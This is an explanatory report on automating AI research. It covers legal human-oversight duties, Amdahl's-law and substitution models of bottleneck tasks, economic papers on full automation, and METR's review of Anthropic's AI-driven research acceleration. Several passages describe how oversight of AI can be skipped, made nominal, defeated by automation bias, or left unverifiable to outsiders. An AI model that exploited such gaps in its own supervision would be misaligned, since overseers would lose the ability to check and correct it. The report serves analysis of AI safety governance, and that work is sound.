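The oversight duty was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed it. The duty will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, according to National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

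Neither law requires people to stay involved in AI research. A laboratory in California could legally automate all of its experiments, and would need to involve a person only if it used software to decide which researchers to dismiss.

### Customers who want a person

People still do some tasks because customers value the person as well as the result. Chess programs have beaten the best human players since the late 1990s, but fans still follow human tournaments. A stronger program can't replace the players, because fans want to see what people can do.

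Customers' preference for human service is weaker when they mainly want the result. Many people switched from bank tellers to cash machines and from travel agents to websites once these were quicker or cheaper. Customers' willingness to pay for human service is therefore more informative than their stated preference for it.

Suppose 100 people each take one lesson a week from a human tutor at $50, and a lesson of equal quality from an AI tutor costs $40. Eighty of them would pay up to $30 extra for a person, and the other twenty up to $50. At first everyone stays with the human tutors. When the AI's price falls to $5, the eighty leave, though nobody's taste has changed. AI now provides 80% of the lessons but accounts for only $400 of the $1,400 that customers spend each week, or 29%. If the remaining customers never change their minds, the automated share levels off at 80% of lessons or 29%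 of spending.

Customers' preference for human service probably won't keep many people in AI research. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday is unlikely to care whether a person or a machine chose the experiments used to develop the chatbot.

### Whether these choices will last

Competition could gradually undo many of these choices. Supervision is expensive, so a company that pays for it may fall behind one that doesn't. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes the cost of the monitoring that OpenAI expanded in August 2026. If monitoring adds 20% to the cost of every training run, the same budget covers about a sixth fewer runs.

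Competitors may also disagree about how much caution they need. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that while OpenAI was introducing new safety practices, Anthropic said its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed its stated safeguards. Axios notes that this could put the two companies on different release schedules just as both prepare to go public. Anthropic argues that a pause by a single laboratory would mainly change which laboratory is ahead.

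Cost has weakened legal duties too. In 2025 Newsom vetoed a broader version of the California bill that would have covered nearly all employment decisions and protected contractors. HR Dive reports that he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even innocuous tools. According to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the narrower bill as well, citing compliance costs.

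But the narrower bill passed a year after the veto, so objections about cost don't always win. A law also burdens a company less than a voluntary rule does, because the company's local competitors must obey it too. OpenAI twice halted development and accepted the cost of more monitoring while it was preparing to sell shares. This is good evidence that a serious failure can lead a company to supervise its AI more closely, but weaker evidence that a company would give up a large advantage for years, since the September pause lasted only 11 days.

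People may also keep a task in name only. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the capacity to oversee AI research from actual oversight, because a company can have skilled reviewers and still skip reviews to save time or money. It also warns that researchers who no longer do the work themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Anthropic quotes an employee who describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

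Even attentive reviewers tend to rely too much on a machine's output, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The AI Act requires developers to make overseers aware of it, but *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the requirement is hard to enforce and doesn't adequately address causes such as a system's design and the setting where people use it. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, one expert complains that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea. The California law has a similar weakness, because a manager may corroborate a dismissal using the same data as the software. If a faulty door sensor recorded an employee as absent, the software and the manager could reach the same wrong conclusion.

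Automation can also improve supervision. Chan and colleagues note that it frees researchers' time for oversight, and that AI systems leave much more detailed records of their work than people do. But whether researchers spend that time on oversight depends on their employer. A supervisor who has to approve 1,000 results in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each, however detailed the records are.

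## What the remaining tasks do to output, and whether it pays to automate them

A task that people still do limits how much they gain from automating everything else, whether they keep it because AI can't do it or because they prefer to do it themselves. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, described this limit in 1967 for machines with several processors. Extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can run at the same time, so the other parts eventually take up most of the running time.

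Amdahl's law works equally well for a research team. Let *s* be the share of working time that the team delegates, and assume that delegation costs nothing. An hour's work then needs only 1 − *s* hours of human time, so output per person rises by a factor of

1/(1 − *s*).

Delegating 26% of working time, to match the share of research that Claude led at Anthropic in August 2026, would make output 1.35 times as large. Delegating 90% would make it 10 times as large, and 99% would make it 100 times as large. The same arithmetic largely explains why chemistry, with its bench work, gains less than computer science in Anthropic's scenarios for science.

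The last few percentage points therefore raise output far more than the first few. Output doubles when the share rises from 0% to 50%, and again when it rises from 98% to 99%. Small errors in estimating the share also matter more near the top. If a laboratory's estimate is 99% but the true share is 97%, it will produce 33 times as much per person as it would with no automation, instead of 100 times.

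### The cost of review

Delegated work still takes some human time, because people have to give instructions and check the results. If this takes a fraction *r* of the time they would need to do the work themselves, output per person rises by a factor of

1/((1 − *s*) + *rs*).

With *r* = 0.2, an hour's worth of delegated work costs 12 minutes of human time.

| Share delegated | No review | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 |
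| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 26% | 1.35 | 1.33 | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| 90% | 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 100 | 17 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 100% | No limit | 20 | 5 | 2 |

Review hardly matters when 26% of the work is delegated, but at 90% it cuts the gain from 10 times to 3.6 times if *r* is 0.2. At the same *r*, a team that delegates everything produces only five times as much, because its members spend all their time on review.

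Review can also be a better target for automation than the tasks people still do themselves. A team that delegates 90% of its work with *r* = 0.2 spends almost twice as much time on review as on its own tasks. If it halves the time each review takes, its output rises from 3.6 to 5.3 times the original level. If it instead delegates all its remaining tasks, its output rises only to 5 times the original level.

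### When more of one task can make up for less of another

Amdahl's law assumes that every unit of output needs the same mix of tasks. A bicycle maker who runs short of frames can't make up for it with extra wheels. But a research laboratory can sometimes make up for choosing experiments less carefully by running more of them.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how well more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is 0, it can't at all. When σ is between 0 and 1, it can to some extent, but output stays limited if any essential task stays limited. When σ is 1 or more, output can grow without limit even if some tasks never expand.

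For σ between 0 and 1, let *yᵢ* be the amount of task *i* that gets done and *wᵢ* its weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. Output *Y* then follows from

1/*Y*ᵖ = Σ *wᵢ*/*yᵢ*ᵖ, where *p* = (1 − σ)/σ.

The right-hand side measures scarcity. The less of a task gets done, the more it adds to the sum, and a task in unlimited supply adds nothing.

With one unit of every task, output is 1. If AI then makes 90% of the tasks unlimited, while people do as much of each remaining task as before, the unlimited tasks drop out of the sum and leave 0.1, so *Y*ᵖ = 10. For σ = 0.25, *p* is 3 and output is the cube root of 10, or about 2.2. For σ = 0.5, *p* is 1 and output is 10. For σ = 0.75, *p* is 1/3 and output is 10 cubed, or 1,000.

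AI has removed nine-tenths of the scarcity in all three cases. The elasticity determines how much output the economy can get from that.

If everyone who used to do the automated 90% of tasks switches to the remaining 10%, each remaining task gets ten times as much labour, and output rises by another factor of ten.

| Elasticity of substitution | People stay in their tasks | People move to the remaining tasks |
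| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2.2 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Amdahl's law is the case in the top right corner, where tasks can't replace one another but people can move freely between them. In the top left corner, unlimited AI work on 90% of tasks adds nothing to output. A laboratory could be close to this case if only its director can choose research directions, or if it lacks computing power, which programmers freed by automation can't replace. The right-hand column also assumes that ten times the labour gets ten times as much of a task done. O-ring jobs benefit from extra human time in a similar way.

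The figures of 1,000 and 10,000 assume unlimited AI work and an elasticity that stays the same however extreme the imbalance becomes, so they are not forecasts. For σ = 0.5, if AI did ten times as much of the automated tasks, output would be 5.3 times as large, compared with 10 times as large if AI did an unlimited amount.

Nobody knows the elasticity for AI research, but there is a hint in Anthropic's code output. Suppose its engineers used to spend half their time on code and needed all their tasks in fixed proportions. If writing code then took no time, they could do twice as much of everything else and would have a use for only twice as much code. They actually merge eight times as much, so either the extra code partly makes up for other work, or a lot of it is padding and projects of little value. Both are probably true to some extent, and separating them would require measuring the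 code's value.

### Automation and growth since 1950

Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply this kind of model to the American economy in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. The elasticity of substitution between tasks in their model is below 1, so each task is a "weak link" that can hold back total output. People or machines do each task, whichever is cheaper. Productivity can rise because machines improve, because people improve, or for other reasons such as better products.

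To tell these apart, the two economists need to know which tasks machines took over and when, but no official statistics record this. They asked Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches the web and writes reports, and call this step "heroic". Its estimate of how much work machines did in 1950 is hard to check. They also assume that labour costs more than average in the tasks about to be automated at any given time. They warn in the draft that their numbers may change.

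Jones and Tonetti's central result is that the gains from automation come after a company switches from a worker to a machine. The company switches when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so it saves nothing at first. It saves money later because machines improve faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti put the difference at 3 percentage points a year or more. At 3 points, if a machine costs the same as a worker today, its productivity relative to that worker doubles in 24 years.

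They then calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950. The private business sector would have lost 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) between 1950 and 2023. In an office where clerks copy every letter by hand, even an infinitely fast adding machine can raise output only so much. According to this calculation, most of the benefit of better machines depended on automating more tasks.

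Jones and Tonetti also project the economy forward, using a model in which automation speeds up the search for new ideas, and those ideas speed up automation in turn. If AI continues the pattern of the whole private sector, growth accelerates but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the entire economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, income in the model becomes infinite around 2060. Infinite income here means that growth keeps accelerating until the model breaks down, which happens only once machines have taken over the last weak links.

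The slow start in both projections follows from the weak links, and it would remain even if the chatbot's estimates were moderately wrong. The dates are much less certain, since AI may spread through a laboratory faster than automation spread through the computer industry. Near-term forecasts also vary a lot. The paper cites estimates that AI will raise annual productivity growth over the next decade by less than 0.1 percentage points or by 0.7, which would make productivity about 1% or 7% higher after ten years.

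### The jump from partial to full automation

Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, studies what happens when machines become able to do the last essential part of a task that still needed people. His model has a task with two essential parts. People and machines can replace each other within each part, but neither part can replace the other. Machines can do only one part under partial automation and both under full automation.

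Here is a numerical example with one worker and an elasticity of 0.5 between the parts. Machine work is measured in workers, so 10 means the machines can do as much as ten people.

| Machine work | Output, partial automation | Worker's share of income | Output, full automation | Worker's share of income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.8 | 91% | 5.5 | 9% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 99% | 50.5 | 1% |

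Under partial automation, output never exceeds 2, because one worker can do only so much of the second part. As machines are added, the worker's labor becomes relatively scarcer and more valuable, until the worker earns nearly all the income. If machines can then also do the second part, output jumps from 1.98 to 50.5, and the worker's share of income falls from 99% to 1% because the machines now compete with the worker.

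Wages and growth can therefore mislead anyone watching for signs that full automation is near. Under partial automation, pay for the people who do the last task should rise right up to the jump. Slow growth despite rapid progress in AI isn't a sign of a permanent limit either. Growiec shows that permanent stagnation requires both an essential task that machines can never fully take over and a constant population whose own productivity doesn't grow.

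Growiec's real-world examples are less convincing. He contrasts Kodak, which employed nearly 145,300 people at its peak, with Instagram, which a team of fifteen founded in 2010 and sold for more than a billion dollars two years later. But Instagram's users took the photographs themselves, and most had bought phones that many thousands of people had helped make. He also describes Amazon as delivering books without any human input, but people work in its warehouses. Both companies automated much of the work and moved some of the rest elsewhere.

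### Whether it pays to automate the last task

The task that most limits output is also the one most worth automating. Under Amdahl's law, automating one more percentage point of the work raises output by 2% when 50% is already automated, and by 11% when 90% is. For a laboratory whose research is worth $1 billion a year, that next point would be worth about $20 million at 50% and $111 million at 90%. Having to review automated work weakens this incentive. With *r* = 0.2, the next point at 90% is worth only about $29 million.

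But the last tasks tend to be harder to automate. Full automation depends on whether the value of automating each task eventually exceeds the cost, and economic models differ on this.

#### Machines that learn from every task

The data that improve machines in *Data-Driven Automation* come from the work itself, whoever does it, so workers train their own replacements. Even if data from one task are useless for every other, full automation follows in the long run as long as

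σ ≤ 1/η,

where η describes how strongly machines benefit from more data.

The condition depends on both σ and η. If machines' productivity at a task is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power η, then output among the tasks machines do is proportional to the data raised to the power ση. When σ and η are both 0.5, a task with twice as much data as another is done only about 1.2 times as much, so the other task's data grow faster in percentage terms and catch up. When σ is 3 and η is still 0.5, the task with more data is done about 2.8 times as much, and its lead grows. Machines then concentrate on the tasks they already do well, and automation can stop or even reverse.

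Weak links have σ below 1, so they meet the condition unless data bring increasing returns. The bottleneck slows growth, but it also draws in work, and that work produces data on the bottleneck task. Companies may still automate too slowly, because each one ignores the value of its data to others. In the model, a planner for the whole economy would at first put more machines on data-poor tasks than the market does.

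Even so, people keep doing some tasks for a very long time. Machines could do them, but human labour is cheaper at the prevailing price of computing power. If full automation means that no task needs a person, this economy could reach it long before people stop working.

#### Restrepo's argument and a limit on computing power

Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) reaches a similar end point by another route. Bara's *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) summarises and then modifies his model. Restrepo assumes that artificial general intelligence can do any human task with enough computing power, so each hour of human work is equivalent to some amount of computation. He calls a task a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of that task or the value of one more unit of it.

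The argument starts from people having a fixed number of hours. As computing power expands, the human hours spent on a bottleneck become more valuable compared with the computing power that could replace them. Replacing those hours takes a finite amount of computing power, so it eventually becomes worthwhile to automate every bottleneck. After that, no employer will pay a worker more than the cost of the computation that does the same job. If $3 of computing can do an hour of somebody's work, their wage can't stay above $3 an hour. Total wages stop growing while output continues to grow, so workers' share of income approaches zero. The argument covers only bottlenecks, and people could go on doing work that growth doesn't depend on.

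Bara splits tasks into cognitive and physical ones and, following Moravec's paradox, lets some physical tasks require far more computation, or an infinite amount. People keep doing part of a physical bottleneck task if automating all of it would take more computing power than the world will ever have. For example, if automating all of a country's nursing would take ten times as many computers as anyone could ever build, people will keep nursing, however well computers write software. In the version of his model where people keep all the physical work and it accounts for half the value of output, workers permanently receive half of all income.

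These results differ because they make different assumptions about whether machines' capacity to do the hardest essential task can grow without limit. In Restrepo's model it can, because computing power grows without limit. In *Data-Driven Automation* it can even with a fixed stock of machines, because data keep making them more productive. Bara gets permanent human work only by assuming that this capacity can't keep growing, either because the price is infinite or because the price is finite and computing power is capped.

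No trend observed so far can settle an assumption about the infinite future. A forecaster needs to know how long the human stage lasts, and Bara's numerical example shows how hard that is to estimate. It assumes that physical work requires ten million times as much computation as cognitive work and that computing power grows by about 22% a year. Machines become able to do all the cognitive work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after 92, so the example ends in full automation. If computing power doubled every year instead, they would be able to do all the physical work after 27 years.

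The example also seems to contain a unit error. Bara gives the world's AI computing capacity as 10²² FLOPS, which normally means operations per second, but then uses 10²² operations per year. Using the per-second figure shortens the 92 years to about six. The qualitative result doesn't depend on these numbers, but the example is no reason to expect a century of human physical work.

### METR's study of Anthropic

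AI research is a useful test of these ideas, because people still do its most important tasks while AI does or assists with most of the others. METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic's recent progress comes from benchmark scores. Thezvi quotes METR's overall judgment that progress on well-specified tasks is "around twice" the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

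The estimate depends on how METR analyses the data, and other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The figure is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR says Anthropic's figure may be higher because its earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The estimate also relies on three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but not released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports an earlier estimate of 1.7, made without the newest of these data.

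METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If that estimate is right, AI alone would have raised progress to about 1.7 times the old rate. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.

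AI can contribute that much even though it can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own, as METR also found. Under Amdahl's law, a team can double its output by halving the human time per result, without removing people from any task.

METR's findings don't establish how close the limit is. In the example with two essential parts, output nearly doubles under partial automation and then stops rising. A forecaster who saw output double could not tell from that alone whether the remaining human work was about to halt progress or full automation was on the way. METR saw no bottlenecks that would take effect within twelve months, but it isn't confident in this conclusion because its view changed several times as it received more information.

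#### What outsiders can check

METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, but often could not say what the evidence was. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. ETV Bharat reports that McCandlish, who replied for the company, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check and called this a trade-off.

The arrangement had other weaknesses, most of which METR disclosed itself. Bot Mutiny reports that, midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR took no payment, but it used free access to Anthropic's models and noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

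The public evidence therefore consists mainly of one benchmark index for a doubling and METR's own statement that AI caused most of it. None of this suggests that METR's conclusion is wrong.

#### What Anthropic has said since

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules, sets a threshold that Cotra summarises as overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it hadn't reached this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

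Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic then announced, in a 10 November amendment to its share prospectus, that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. In documentation dated one day earlier, the company wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably hadn't met it. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the documentation concerns a single model and the announcement concerns the direction of the company's research. The announcement is therefore partly a projection itself and adds little independent evidence to METR's.

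At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI can't yet build its own successor but may be able to soon. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that the company will now wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. The post objects that outsiders can't verify the wait and that Anthropic decides which research is exempt as safety work.

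### How much faster the researchers work

Anthropic's staff report gains much larger than a doubling. Their median estimate was fourfold in March 2026, and by October estimates had risen further. According to The Indian Express, people using the best internal model then put the gain at around 12 times on average, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR gives these answers very little weight. They came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the company to the same degree. METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey in May for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and pointed to its own research on how badly people judge such speed-ups.

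The question is also ambiguous. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes several things that "four times as productive" could mean:

- Everybody at the company might as well be working four times as fast, in meetings and in thought as well as in code.
- The company might as well have four times as many employees, which helps much less, because people have to coordinate.
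- The work that staff did last week would have taken four times as long without AI. This can be true even if AI mostly led them to do work of little value.

Only with the first meaning does a simple formula connect the speed of researchers to the speed of AI progress. Redwood Research assumes that two-thirds of progress comes from better algorithms and one-third from more computing power for training. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If labour becomes *L* times as fast and computing power stays the same, AI progress speeds up by a factor of

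(2/3) · *L*ᵃ + 1/3,

where *a* measures how much the search for algorithms depends on labour. The preferred value is 0.55, but 0.3 and 0.7 are also somewhat plausible.

| *a* | Progress if labour is 4 times as fast | Progress if labour is 12 times as fast | Labour speed-up needed to double progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

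When this post appeared, its best guess for the true speed-up of labour was a factor of about 1.55, far below the staff's figure of four. With *a* = 0.55, that would speed up progress by only about 18%. The post said a true fourfold speed-up would be a reason to expect full automation of AI research much sooner.

Cotra works backwards from METR's result and reaches an estimate close to the staff's. If training compute grows as before, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. She widens this to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain. She then assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so she squares the figure and finds that labour has to be 4 to 9 times as fast. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the help from AI must keep growing just to maintain the new pace, which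 brings her estimate to perhaps 10 times.

The agreement between 10 and 12 is less impressive than it looks. Combining METR's attribution of 80% to AI with Redwood Research's preferred formula gives a necessary speed-up of about 3.8, and either of the other values of *a* would change it considerably. It still seems safe to say that doubling overall progress requires more than doubling researchers' speed, because progress also depends on computing power, and AI hasn't made that grow any faster.

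Amdahl's law provides another check on the figure of 12. If researchers need every kind of task in fixed proportions, working 12 times as fast means that human work, including all review, can take only a twelfth of the time it used to, or about 8%. In August, people at Anthropic still did up to 10% of the work with less AI involvement than level 3, and they closely directed most of the rest. To reach a twelvefold speed-up by October, AI would have to save a lot of time on those tasks too, or make up for them with many more experiments and much more code.
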